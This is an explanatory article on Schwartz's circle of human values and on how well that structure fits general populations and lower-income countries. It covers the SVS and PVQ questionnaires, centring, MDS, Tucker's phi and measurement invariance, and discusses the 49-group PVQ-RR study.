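# How well Schwartz's circle of human values fits general populations and lower-income countries

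## The value circle and how its fit is tested

The theory of basic human values describes what people treat as important in life and how those priorities fit together. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has developed it since the late 1980s, and it is now the predominant model of values in the social sciences. It claims that people in all cultures recognise the same short list of basic values, and that these values form one circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting values opposite each other.

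Most of the early support for the circle came from studies of students and schoolteachers. In general populations, especially in less developed countries, researchers often found that one axis of the circle was weak. Psychologists still disagree about whether this reflects small deviations from a universal pattern, a real difference between societies, or poor measurement. The question is hard to settle partly because the same set of answers can pass one test of the circle and fail another.

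### Ten values and the reason for a circle

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defined values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. This definition includes security and independence but excludes thirst and a preference for blue ties. He derived his list of values from three requirements every society must meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival and smooth functioning of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the autonomy required in dealing with other people.

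The table below lists the ten values in their order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first. The left-hand column shows the four higher-order values, Schwartz's broad groupings of the ten.

| Higher-order value | Basic value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection of all people and of nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact |
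| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of actions likely to upset others or violate norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards of competence |
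| On the border | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

The circle rests on the assumption that pursuing one value helps or hinders the pursuit of others. Someone seeking personal success tends to neglect people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who accepts inherited customs tends to forgo novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both call for behaviour that one's close group approves of. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, wrote that people can pursue compatible values in the same action, while pursuing one of two conflicting values inhibits or rules out pursuing the other.

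The same reasoning links each pair of neighbouring values. Power and achievement share a concern with social superiority, achievement and hedonism share a concern with self-centred satisfaction, and hedonism and stimulation share a desire for pleasant arousal. Two links close the circle. Self-direction is next to universalism because both involve relying on one's own judgement and being comfortable with diversity, and security is next to power because both involve controlling relationships and resources to ward off uncertainty. If either link is weak in a population, the circle is weak at that point, and the problems in less developed countries arise at these two links.

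The boundaries between values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) compare the value circle to the colour circle, which can be divided into any number of colours. Schwartz's refined theory divides the value circle into 19 values by subdividing six of the original ten and adding two on the borders: face (security and power through one's public image) and humility (recognising one's insignificance). In the original theory, tradition and conformity, unlike the other values, share a single wedge, with tradition on the outside, because both subordinate the self to social expectations.

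Schwartz's theory specifies the order of the values around the circle but not the distances between them. The psychologist Louis Guttman coined the word "circumplex" in 1954 for a pattern in which a variable's correlations with the others fall as one moves away from it around a circle and rise again past the opposite point. He distinguished a strict form with equal spacing, the circulant, from a looser form with unequal spacing, the quasi-circumplex (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012, *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*). Schwartz's theory requires only the quasi-circumplex, so it predicts which correlations are higher than others. Opposite values may correlate negatively, positively or not at all, and two neighbours may correlate negatively so long as each correlates even more negatively with values further away.

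The order of the values lets researchers relate an attitude or trait to the whole system at once, provided the values form the same circle in the population being studied. If a trait correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should decline in both directions around the circle. Religiosity, for example, usually has its highest correlation with tradition and its lowest with hedonism.

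### Two pairs of axes on one circle

Schwartz originally summarised the circle with two axes. One runs from openness to change to conservation, or from independence to restraint. The other runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence, or from self-interest to concern for others. The same circle can also be described by other pairs of axes at an angle to these, and the dispute is about a pair rotated by roughly 45 degrees.

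Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, define it as follows. The social–person axis sets self-transcendence and conservation, which regulate how a person relates to other people and to society, against self-enhancement and openness to change, which regulate the expression of a person's own abilities and interests. The growth–protection axis sets self-transcendence and openness to change, which express self-expansion, against self-enhancement and conservation, which express self-protection and the avoidance of anxiety. Each higher-order value thus combines one pole of each axis:

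| | Social focus | Person focus |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Self-transcendence | Openness to change |
| Self-protection | Conservation | Self-enhancement |

Values in diagonally opposite cells differ on both axes, and these diagonals are Schwartz's original axes. Values in adjacent cells agree on one axis and differ on the other. For example, self-transcendence and openness to change are both growth values, but self-transcendence has a social focus and openness to change has a personal one. Their correlation depends on which axis people in the sample differ on more. If people differ mainly in social against personal focus, self-transcendence will correlate more with conservation and less with openness to change, although the theory places it next to both. The diagonals can still be strongly opposed, so a researcher who checks only the original axes may find nothing wrong in a country where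 the growth–protection axis has almost vanished.

Some values do not fit neatly into one of the four cells. Hedonism shares features of both openness to change and self-enhancement, and Rudnev and colleagues grouped it with openness because it was closer to openness in about 70% of samples. Achievement has elements of both growth and self-protection. They followed earlier work in grouping it with self-enhancement, so a partly growth-oriented value is counted as a self-protection value.

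### The questionnaires

The oldest instrument is the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS). Respondents read lists of abstract values, pick the most and least important on each list as anchors, and then rate the values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The format assumes that people have already put their values into words. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, first issued in 2003, Schwartz (2023) acknowledged that people with little or no education have difficulty with this format.

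His remedy was the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of what different people find important and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Researchers infer respondents' values from these ratings. Schwartz and his colleagues simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Respondents are asked to compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because this keeps their attention on the one or two goals described. The reverse comparison might bring many irrelevant traits to mind.

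The PVQ comes in several lengths. The 40-item version (PVQ-40) is the earlier research instrument. The European Social Survey (ESS), which has sampled national populations across Europe since 2002, used a 21-item version (PVQ-21) with two items for each value except universalism, which has three. The World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many poorer countries, used ten adapted items, one per value, in its fifth and sixth waves. The revised questionnaire (PVQ-RR) has 57 single-sentence items, three for each of the 19 refined values.

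The table gives a sample item from each. The last two columns come from the comparison in Schwartz's repository. Reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as answers to the items for a value agree more closely. The final column gives the share of samples in which all ten values occupied separate regions of a statistical map.

| Instrument | Items | Sample item | Mean reliability, ten values | Samples separating all ten |
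|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)" | .61 | 30% |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | "It is important to him to be rich" (first of two sentences) | .64 | 44% |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | "people should follow rules at all times, even when no-one is watching" (end of the second of two sentences) | .57 | 79% |
| WVS version | 10 | "It is important to this person to have a good time; to 'spoil' oneself" | not given | not given |
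| PVQ-RR | 57 | "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" | .77 | 80% |

These percentages are not a fair comparison of the instruments. Every ESS sample exceeded 1,000 people and came from a relatively developed country, while most samples for the other three instruments had 150 to 300 respondents and came from both richer and poorer countries. The values are easier to separate in large samples and in wealthy countries. The low reliabilities of the short forms are also partly by design, because Schwartz chose items to cover different sides of a value. For example, one item for power concerns money and another concerns authority. The WVS version has only one item per value, so researchers cannot check whether items for the same value agree.

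From Round 12 (2025–26), the ESS replaced the PVQ-21 with 20 shorter, gender-neutral items that respondents complete on their own (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025, *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*). Almost all are single sentences, because critics had objected that two-sentence portraits combined two questions in one item. Researchers cannot directly compare the new scores with the old, so the series behind much of the European evidence ended with Round 11.

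### Centring

People use rating scales differently. Some rate nearly everything as important, while others keep to the middle. Centring, also called ipsatizing, adjusts for this by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. If one person rates three values 6, 5 and 4 and another rates them 4, 3 and 2, both have centred ratings of +1, 0 and −1, because they put the values in the same order with the same gaps between them.

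Schwartz considers this kind of correction critical because, he argues, people act on trade-offs between values, so their relative priorities are what matter. He also accepts leaving the ratings as they are and controlling for each person's average in the analysis instead.

Centring changes the correlations a great deal. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centred ratings in six samples. Between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the raw value scores were positive, including many between supposedly opposite values. Respondents' average ratings correlated at .98 or higher with the first principal component, the single weighted combination of the ten values that accounts for the most variance. Centring is therefore almost the same as removing the largest common factor from the data. Centred ratings fitted a perfect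 circle better than raw ones in all six samples. In the 2012 ESS data, the misfit was .101 with raw ratings and .045 with centred ones. When no circle was imposed, raw ratings fitted a flat map slightly better than centred ones.

Researchers dispute whether the discarded average reflects only a habit of answering. The usual explanation is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with most items, or rate them highly, whatever their content. Borg and Bardi suspect that the average also reflects something substantive, because Europeans with higher averages more often reported a sense of direction in life, with a correlation of .22. Centring can also push correlations in a negative direction, so the sign of a correlation between two values is hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher treated the ratings.

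### Maps and rotation

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) has been the usual test of the circle. The researcher computes the correlation between every pair of items or values, and a program places each item or value as a point on a flat map, with more strongly correlated ones closer together. An index called Stress measures how far the distances on the map depart from those implied by the correlations, with zero as a perfect fit. The researcher then checks whether each value's points occupy their own region and whether the regions follow the theoretical order.

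Steinmetz and colleagues object that reading an MDS map leaves much to the analyst's judgement, and they cite earlier work showing that MDS is biased towards circular arrangements. Rudnev and colleagues point out that distance on a map reflects only the relative size of correlations, so values that are far apart do not necessarily conflict. If all the correlations in a sample lie between .2 and .7, the values that correlate at .2 will sit at opposite ends of the map, even though people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly.

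To compare countries, researchers replace some of the judgement with a number. The orientation of an MDS map is arbitrary, so they first turn each country's map until it lies as nearly as possible over a target map, a step called Procrustes rotation. They then compare the two sets of coordinates one dimension at a time with Tucker's phi. If $x_i$ is the position of value $i$ on one dimension of the country's map and $y_i$ its position on the target,

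$$\phi = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum x_i^2 \sum y_i^2}}.$$

Researchers conventionally treat a phi above .90, or .95 on a stricter standard, as congruent and a phi below .85 as not congruent. Schwartz and Cieciuch collected PVQ-RR data from 49 cultural groups and used the average map of all 49, weighted equally, as their target after confirming that its order matched the theory. Each phi therefore measures how closely a group resembles the average group. In the target map, the first dimension corresponds to the social–person axis and the second largely to the growth–protection axis, so the second phi is the one relevant to the dispute.

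### Models that can fail

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items reflect which value, then estimates how well that model reproduces the relations among the answers. Three indices of fit are commonly used, and Schwartz and Cieciuch treat a model as reasonable if the comparative fit index (CFI) is at least .90, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is at most .08, and the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is at most .06.

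This test can be much stricter than a map. According to the repository, the PVQ-21 separated all ten values on the maps of 79% of samples. Yet Schwartz and Cieciuch, citing an earlier factor-analytic study, report that it distinguishes only seven, because some neighbouring values have to be merged. The two results are compatible because clusters of points on a map count as separate if a boundary can be drawn between them, even if they nearly touch, whereas a factor model cannot separate two values that correlate almost perfectly.

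Factor analyses of values usually do not test the circle itself. Opposing values affect each other's items, which complicates a single large model, so Schwartz and Cieciuch followed common practice and fitted a separate model within each higher-order value. Such models can show whether neighbouring values such as conformity and tradition are distinct, but not whether growth opposes protection. An earlier study by Schwartz and Klaus Boehnke built the circle into a factor model by constraining the correlations between values, but as Steinmetz and colleagues note, it pooled 46 samples and so could not show differences between cultures.

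Michael Browne's circumplex model, which Steinmetz and colleagues applied to 318 correlation matrices, tests the ring directly. It treats the correlation between two values as a function of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\rho(\theta) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\cos\theta + \beta_2\cos 2\theta + \dots$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The program CIRCUM uses a correlation matrix to estimate each value's angle and its communality, the share of its variance that the circle accounts for. Values with low communality lie nearer the centre. CIRCUM also estimates the correlation between error-free scores at opposite points of the circle. A large $\beta_0$ raises every correlation and can make opposites correlate positively, as one would expect if acquiescence affects all the answers.

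Data can fit this model well without matching Schwartz's circle. In a group of 17 matrices, many from English-speaking and Latin American countries, Steinmetz and colleagues found an RMSEA of .038, well within their limit of .06. But all ten values fell in one half of the circle, two of them were out of order, and the correlation between opposite points was .62. Researchers therefore have to inspect the angles as well as the fit.

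### Three levels of invariance

Separate tests are used to assess measurement invariance, which is evidence that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Invariance has three levels, each more demanding than the one before.

Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same values in every group. Metric invariance adds that the items reflect those values equally strongly, so a given difference in how much people value tradition produces the same difference in their answers in every group. Researchers can then compare how values correlate with other things across groups. Scalar invariance adds that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer on average in every group. Without it, a difference between two countries' averages may come from the wording. If a translation makes "follow traditions" sound more like plain good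 manners, that country's scores will rise even if its people are no more traditional.

Researchers test each level of invariance by refitting the model with more parameters held equal across groups and measuring how much the fit worsens. Schwartz and Cieciuch accept metric invariance if CFI changes by no more than .01 and either RMSEA changes by no more than .015 or SRMR by no more than .03. For scalar invariance, the SRMR limit is .01. They consider scalar invariance rarely attained and did not expect to reach it with so many groups.

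Invariance in this sense concerns how questionnaire items relate to values, not how the values relate to each other. Rudnev and colleagues call differences in how the values relate to each other a lack of structural invariance. A questionnaire can work equally well in two countries even if their value structures differ.

### An illustration: from circle to line

A small invented example, free of measurement error, shows what a weak growth–protection axis does to the circle. Give each person a score $S$ on the social–person axis (high means social) and an independent score $G$ on the growth–protection axis (high means growth). Across people, $S$ has variance $a$ and $G$ has variance $b$. Each higher-order value is then a sum of its two poles:

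- self-transcendence: $S + G$
- openness to change: $-S + G$
- conservation: $S - G$
- self-enhancement: $-S - G$

All four have variance $a + b$. The covariance of self-transcendence with openness to change is $b - a$, because they share $G$ and take $S$ with opposite signs. Their correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{b-a}{a+b}.$$

The correlation of self-transcendence with conservation is the same number with the sign reversed. With self-enhancement it is always −1.

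| $b$ relative to $a$ | With openness to change | With conservation | With self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| one third | −.50 | .50 | −1 |
| one ninth | −.80 | .80 | −1 |
| zero | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the four values are plotted with $\sqrt{a}$ as the horizontal distance from the centre and $\sqrt{b}$ as the vertical distance, equal variances place them at the corners of a square, and the full ring of values forms a circle around it. When $b$ is one ninth of $a$, the square becomes a rectangle three times as wide as it is high, and the circle becomes an ellipse of the same proportions. When $b = 0$, the ellipse becomes a line, with self-transcendence and conservation together at one end and openness to change and self-enhancement at the other. Maps that use correlations put all values on the same scale, so the flattening first appears on them as crowding towards the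 two ends. Random error in the answers then tends to pull the values nearest the growth and protection poles towards the centre.

To add acquiescence, suppose each person raises all four ratings by the same amount, which has variance $c$ across people and is independent of the other scores. The correlation between opposites becomes $(c-a-b)/(a+b+c)$, which is zero when $c$ equals $a+b$ and positive when $c$ is larger. Centring removes the added amount exactly because the four original scores sum to zero for every person. In real data, the scores without acquiescence may not sum to zero, so centring may not remove acquiescence exactly.

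Most of the standard tests would miss the flattening in this example. Tucker's phi does not change when every coordinate on an axis shrinks by the same factor, so it equals 1 on both axes for any $b$ above zero. In real data, a short axis lowers phi because random error makes up more of each coordinate, but a rearrangement of the values lowers it too. Browne's model would also fit perfectly, because a quasi-circumplex permits any spacing. The angle between self-transcendence and openness to change would widen from 90 degrees when the axes have equal variances to about 143 degrees when one has a ninth of the other's variance. Metric invariance would hold because the link between items and values is unchanged. The flattening is visible in the sign and size of the correlations between neighbouring higher-order values, which is why Rudnev and colleagues analysed those correlations directly instead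 of using MDS.

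## The case that the structure is nearly universal

Nobody in this dispute denies that people in different countries care about different things. The claim of universality is about how their values fit together. In *Basic Human Values*, an overview of his theory, Schwartz holds that people in all cultures recognise the ten values but give them different degrees of importance. He argues that the same conflicts and compatibilities among these values apparently organise everyone's priorities.

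People's value priorities can change without changing the structure, and vice versa, because priorities are measured by average ratings and the structure by correlations between values. Schwartz notes that people who suffer economic hardship give more importance to power and security. If everyone in a country rated those two values one point higher, their averages would rise, but every correlation between values would stay the same.

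Schwartz has usually hedged the claim. In his 1994 article, he called the two original axes "very nearly universal" but wrote that the precise order of all ten values was not. He described the full circle as a reasonable approximation in the vast majority of samples. The theory fixes only the order of the values, so uneven gaps between them do not count against it, even if they flatten the circle into a long ellipse. The theory fails in a population only if values change places or crowd together so closely that no order remains. Defenders can therefore accept that the growth–protection axis is weaker in some countries and still call the structure the same.

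### Evidence from students and teachers

Schwartz published the first large test, *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with data from 20 countries. When he averaged the first 36 samples into one map, all ten values occupied separate regions. Tradition lay outside conformity, contrary to an earlier version of the theory, so he revised the circle to match. The 1992 map is therefore not independent evidence for where the circle places tradition relative to conformity.

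An average map can match the theory perfectly even when many individual samples don't, because averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each sample. Mapping each sample separately is a harder test. By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents. Schoolteachers made up 41 of the samples, university students 42, adults in mixed occupations 12, and adolescents two. He mapped the SVS items separately for each sample and drew boundaries around the items belonging to each value. He counted a region as a value if at least 70% of its items were ones he had judged in advance could express that value.

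All ten values had their own regions in only 29% of samples. Most of the failures occurred because neighbouring values, such as benevolence and conformity, shared a region, which the theory allows because it treats the values as a continuum. In 84% of samples, every value either had its own region or shared one with a neighbour.

The method could also rule out a proposed value. Schwartz had included items for an eleventh value, spirituality, but it formed a region in only 42% of samples even after he relaxed the criterion, so he concluded that it was not reliable across cultures. In 19 samples, local researchers added values they thought were missing. Only one new region appeared, among Polish teachers, and it consisted of four items about good citizenship. Among Polish students, the same items fell within the security region.

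To score the order of the values, Schwartz counted how many swaps of adjacent values would turn the observed order into the theoretical one. For example, a sample needed one swap if hedonism appeared between stimulation and self-direction. Ten samples matched perfectly, and the median was 1.7 swaps. All but one sample fit significantly better than a random order would, based on a cut-off of seven swaps.

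Fitting better than a random order is weak evidence for the circle. If universalism moved away from self-direction, past benevolence, conformity and tradition, to sit next to security, one of the two links that close the circle would break, yet the change would take at most three moves. The near-universal axes are also less informative than they appear. Schwartz found openness opposed to conservation in 96 of the 97 samples and self-enhancement opposed to self-transcendence in 94, but both oppositions can appear even when the growth–protection axis is almost absent.

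Teachers, students and other adults matched the circle about equally well. Samples from Europe and other Western countries matched it somewhat better than samples from the Far East and South America, though every region had some very close matches. Brazilian students needed no moves to match the circle, while Mexican teachers needed 6.5. Samples from a single country could differ almost as much. One sample of Chinese teachers needed 1.5 moves and another, from Hebei, needed 6. Schwartz limited his conclusion to contemporary literate cultures because every respondent had to read a long list of abstract nouns and adjectives.

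In *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (1995), Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv used 88 samples from 40 countries to test whether the mismatches were real. In the average sample, about 16% of the single values, or roughly nine of the 56, fell outside their usual region, and one pair of neighbouring values merged. Schwartz and Sagiv then compared random halves of the same sample, as well as repeated answers from the same people. A mismatch that appears in only one half is probably noise, while one that appears in both is a stable feature of the group. They attributed about two thirds of the mismatches to unreliable measurement and one third to culture.

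The division supports a common structure with small local departures. But it separates out only random error, and some measurement errors are consistent. If a translation gives "social order" a sense of military discipline, for example, the item will appear in the same wrong place in both halves of the sample. Some of the third that Schwartz and Sagiv attributed to culture could therefore come from the questionnaire.

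All of this evidence depended on people interpreting maps. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, carried out what they called the first statistical test of the theory. They used two sets of 23 samples, with 10,857 respondents from 27 countries, so that one set could check the other. In both sets, the data supported ten distinct values and a modified quasi-circumplex, which fitted better than a simple circumplex. Because they pooled the samples, the results were good evidence for the average structure but not for the structure in any single country.

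Most of the samples behind these results were also unrepresentative of the general population. In his proposal to the ESS, Schwartz counted 210 SVS samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents. He listed 111 samples of undergraduates, 74 of schoolteachers, 22 of other adults recruited for convenience, 10 of adolescents and 16 representative of a nation or region. These figures add up to 233, so some samples may appear under two headings. Students and teachers account for about four fifths of the list, and representative samples for well under a tenth. Such samples can establish that educated people in many cultures organise their values in similar ways, but not whether less educated people in those cultures do too.

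### A questionnaire for people with little schooling

According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, Schwartz designed the PVQ for people who struggled with the abstract SVS, including adolescents and the less educated. The new format also made it possible to test whether the circle had failed in some populations because people struggled with abstract words. If so, it should reappear when the same people judged concrete portraits.

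In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001) gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to representative samples of 3,210 people in South Africa and 5,867 in Italy, and to 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 to 14. In all three groups, the relations among the values resembled the theoretical circle. The researchers concluded that the theory held in cultures "previously beyond its range".

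The African results were less tidy than the Italian ones. In his ESS proposal, Schwartz wrote that a few values were not clearly distinct among Black South Africans or Ugandan girls, but that the PVQ had still produced a much better structure in both countries than the SVS had. A fault in the SVS would explain this improvement better than a difference in how these populations organise their values. Either could still explain why a few values were not clearly distinct.

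The argument also requires the two questionnaires to measure the same values. Schwartz and colleagues checked this with 200 Israeli students, and Schwartz's proposal gives correlations from a study of this kind, adjusted for each student's average rating. Power measured by the PVQ correlated at .60 with power measured by the SVS, at .39 with the neighbouring value of achievement and at −.43 with universalism, on the opposite side of the circle. The two measures of security correlated at .67, and the two measures of conformity at .44. Researchers found much the same among students in Germany and Ukraine. But the SVS already worked for students. It is reasonable to assume that the PVQ measures the same values among people who could not cope with the SVS, but researchers cannot use those people's SVS answers to confirm it.

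### Forty-nine groups and one average map

The best evidence for a near-universal structure now comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who tested the PVQ-RR in 32 languages. Their data, collected between 2017 and 2020, cover 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups on every inhabited continent. Most groups are whole countries, but Canada, Israel and Switzerland have two groups each and Russia has three.

On the average map that Schwartz and Cieciuch used as their target, all 19 refined values appeared in the predicted order, but they were unevenly spaced. Values within the same higher-order value clustered together. Face lay in a large gap between conservation and self-enhancement, and humility lay in another between self-transcendence and conservation. Societal security was slightly closer to the centre because it correlated with universalism more than expected. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that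 both values express concern for the wider society.

Self-transcendence is at the upper left of the map, conservation at the lower left, openness to change at the upper right, and self-enhancement at the lower right. The horizontal dimension therefore runs roughly from social focus on the left to personal focus on the right, and the vertical dimension runs roughly from growth at the top to protection at the bottom.

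Tucker's phi measures how closely each group's own map matched this average. On the first dimension, it averaged .964 and exceeded .90 in all 49 groups. On the second, it averaged .930 and varied about twice as much between groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch write that 40 groups exceeded .90 on the second dimension, and that only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below .85, which indicates a clear lack of congruence. However, their summary table marks 41 groups as exceeding .90 and only eight as missing it. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall result, but if 40 is correct, the ninth group that missed .90 is unidentified.

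The table below lists the eight groups from the summary table. Its last column shows the higher-order values whose factor model fell short on the comparative fit index (CFI).

| Group | People | Mean age (SD) | Language | Models below the CFI limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 601 | 19.0 (2.4) | Spanish | none |
| Ecuador | 514 | 41.5 (10.8) | Spanish | openness to change |
| Ghana | 400 | 22.9 (1.5) | English | self-enhancement |
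| Indonesia | 543 | 21.3 (2.5) | Indonesian | conservation, self-enhancement |
| Israel, Arab citizens | 420 | 22.0 (2.8) | Arabic | conservation, self-enhancement |
| Philippines | 522 | 32.1 (8.1) | Filipino | openness to change, self-enhancement |
| South Korea | 271 | 21.1 (3.1) | Korean | openness to change |
| Turkey | 343 | 21.8 (2.3) | Turkish | conservation |

Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because India and Vietnam pass on both dimensions while South Korea, a much richer country, does not. The list does not follow a simple cultural boundary either, since Japan, China and Hong Kong pass but South Korea does not, and Peru and Colombia pass but Ecuador does not.

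Small samples do not explain the failures either. Schwartz and Cieciuch found no effect of sample size on congruence across the 49 groups. Romania, Estonia, Ukraine and Siberia all passed with fewer than 235 respondents each, while Ecuador and the Philippines failed with more than 500.

However, according to the summary table, all eight groups that miss .90 on the second dimension come from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those places supply 29 of the 49 groups (counting all three Russian groups as European), and all 29 pass. The overall pass rate of just over 80% therefore combines 100% there with 60% elsewhere. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the target is the average of all the groups and these 29 supply most of it. But the same target produced no gap on the first dimension, where every group passed.

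Either a short axis or a rearrangement of the values can lower phi, and the figures Schwartz and Cieciuch report do not show which happened in Ecuador, Ghana or the Philippines. Defenders can say that the predicted order still holds if the axis is merely short, but not if universalism falls among the conservation values.

Schwartz and Cieciuch repeated the analysis with the ten original values. Average phi rose slightly, to .968 on the first dimension and .938 on the second, but fewer groups exceeded .90, with 48 doing so on the first and 38 on the second. The Philippines missed the criterion on both, so even the social–person axis has one exception when the 19 values are combined into ten.

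They also compared this result with an earlier analysis of the SVS by the psychologist Ronald Fischer, which measured how closely 53 samples of teachers matched their own overall map. The average congruence was only .525, compared with .953 for the PVQ-RR. The samples differed as well as the questionnaires, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the PVQ-RR. But the difference is very large, which supports the view that much of the older misfit came from the SVS. Fischer's result also weakens the early evidence for universality. The SVS maps of teachers had looked close to the theory when judges drew boundaries by eye, but the numerical agreement between such maps was poor.

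### Whether the questions work the same way everywhere

A shared circle would mean little if people understood the questions differently, so Schwartz and Cieciuch also fitted a factor model for each higher-order value in every group. The self-transcendence model met every criterion in all but one group, where it missed one. The openness and conservation models met each criterion in at least 84% of groups.

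The model for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power over people and resources, fit least well. It met the CFI criterion in 38 groups but the RMSEA criterion in only 22. This is surprising because, in his maps of the 1994 data, Schwartz found separate regions for achievement in 94% of samples and for power in 92%, more often than for any other value.

In the 27 groups where the model fell short on at least one criterion, Schwartz and Cieciuch looked for changes that would improve it. Most often they added a correlated error, which allows the answers to two items to resemble each other for reasons besides the value they share. They did this for the items about having ambitions and being successful in 13 groups, and for the items about the power that money brings and being wealthy in seven. The two items in each pair mean nearly the same thing, while the third item measuring the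 same value is about recognition or display. In five groups they let the achievement item about recognition count partly as a measure of power over people, since people may have influence over those who admire them.

With these repairs, the model was acceptable in all 49 groups. The repairs make sense, but the improved fit is weak evidence of universality, because Schwartz and Cieciuch chose the repairs after seeing where the model failed, and different groups needed different ones. Testing the repaired models on a new sample from each country would show whether they still fit. The repairs also don't change the maps, so the groups that fell below .90 on the growth–protection axis still do.

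The next question was whether the items worked equally well across groups. The table shows the CFI for models of increasing strictness, fitted to all 49 groups at once. Schwartz and Cieciuch set .01 as the largest acceptable drop from one column to the next.

| Higher-order value | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
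| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |
| Self-enhancement, with two correlated errors | .963 | .942 | .820 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that the first three models have configural and metric invariance, although the CFI for openness falls by .011 in the rounded figures, slightly more than they allow. The original self-enhancement model failed even at the configural level because its RMSEA was .088. Adding the two correlated errors solved that problem. They describe the revised model as nearly acceptable at the metric level, though its CFI falls by .021, about twice their limit. No model comes close to scalar invariance.

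Metric invariance is enough to test the universality claim, because the claim concerns how values relate to each other rather than their averages. But it does not establish the claim, because two countries with metric invariance can still differ in the structure of their values.

Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that the trouble with self-enhancement may account for the lower congruence on the growth–protection axis. In a rough check using their summary table, four of the eight groups below .90 on that axis also have a self-enhancement model below the CFI limit, compared with seven of the 41 groups that pass. The two problems tend to occur together, but the other four groups (Ecuador, Costa Rica, South Korea and Turkey) have acceptable self-enhancement models by this measure, even though Ecuador is one of the three worst cases on the axis.

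The pattern is stronger when all four higher-order values are included. Seven of the eight groups have at least one model with a CFI below the limit, compared with 11 of the other 41. For self-enhancement, the CFI was the most lenient of the three criteria, so this check may understate the problem. The pattern is consistent with poor measurement distorting the map, but also with people in these groups dividing up the values differently, which would make a model based on Schwartz's divisions fit badly.

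### Who answered, and where the model fits best

The 49 samples were not designed to represent their countries. Researchers who wanted to use the PVQ-RR recruited respondents for their own studies and agreed to give Schwartz the values data. Some collected answers on paper and others online, and most used convenience samples. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that this variety made the test stricter, because differences in age, sex and procedure should make it harder to find the same structure everywhere.

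The point about differences between samples is fair, but it doesn't cover people who were never sampled. In Ghana the respondents were 22.9 years old on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 years, and they answered in English, so their results tell us little about older Ghanaians or those who left school early. The samples from Vietnam, Peru and Colombia, all of which passed, had average ages between 20 and 22, while the averages in Britain, the United States and German-speaking Switzerland were above 40. Ghana and South Africa were the only African countries, and the South African respondents also answered in English. The survey in which Black South Africans had given less clear results in 2001 used eight languages.

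If the circle fits less educated people less well, as experience with the SVS suggests, these samples overstate how well it fits whole populations in poorer countries. But youth and education do not guarantee a good fit, since six of the eight groups that fell below .90 on the growth–protection axis had an average age between 19 and 23.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60. Their sample was larger and more varied than Schwartz and Cieciuch's Chinese sample of 1,201 people, whose average age was 24, and the questionnaire still measured the 19 values and the four higher-order values consistently. The PVQ-RR therefore works beyond young adults in at least one middle-income country, although China was already among the groups that fitted well.

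The result hardest to reconcile with a nearly universal structure comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch themselves. Their model of self-enhancement values fit worst in the Philippines, Ghana and the Arab group in Israel, so they compared model fit with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The self-enhancement model tended to fit better where the index was higher, with correlations of .55 for CFI and −.41 for RMSEA (lower RMSEA means better fit). They speculate that pursuing self-interest is both more necessary and more acceptable where resources are scarce, and that people there have less reason to distinguish wealth from status or success.

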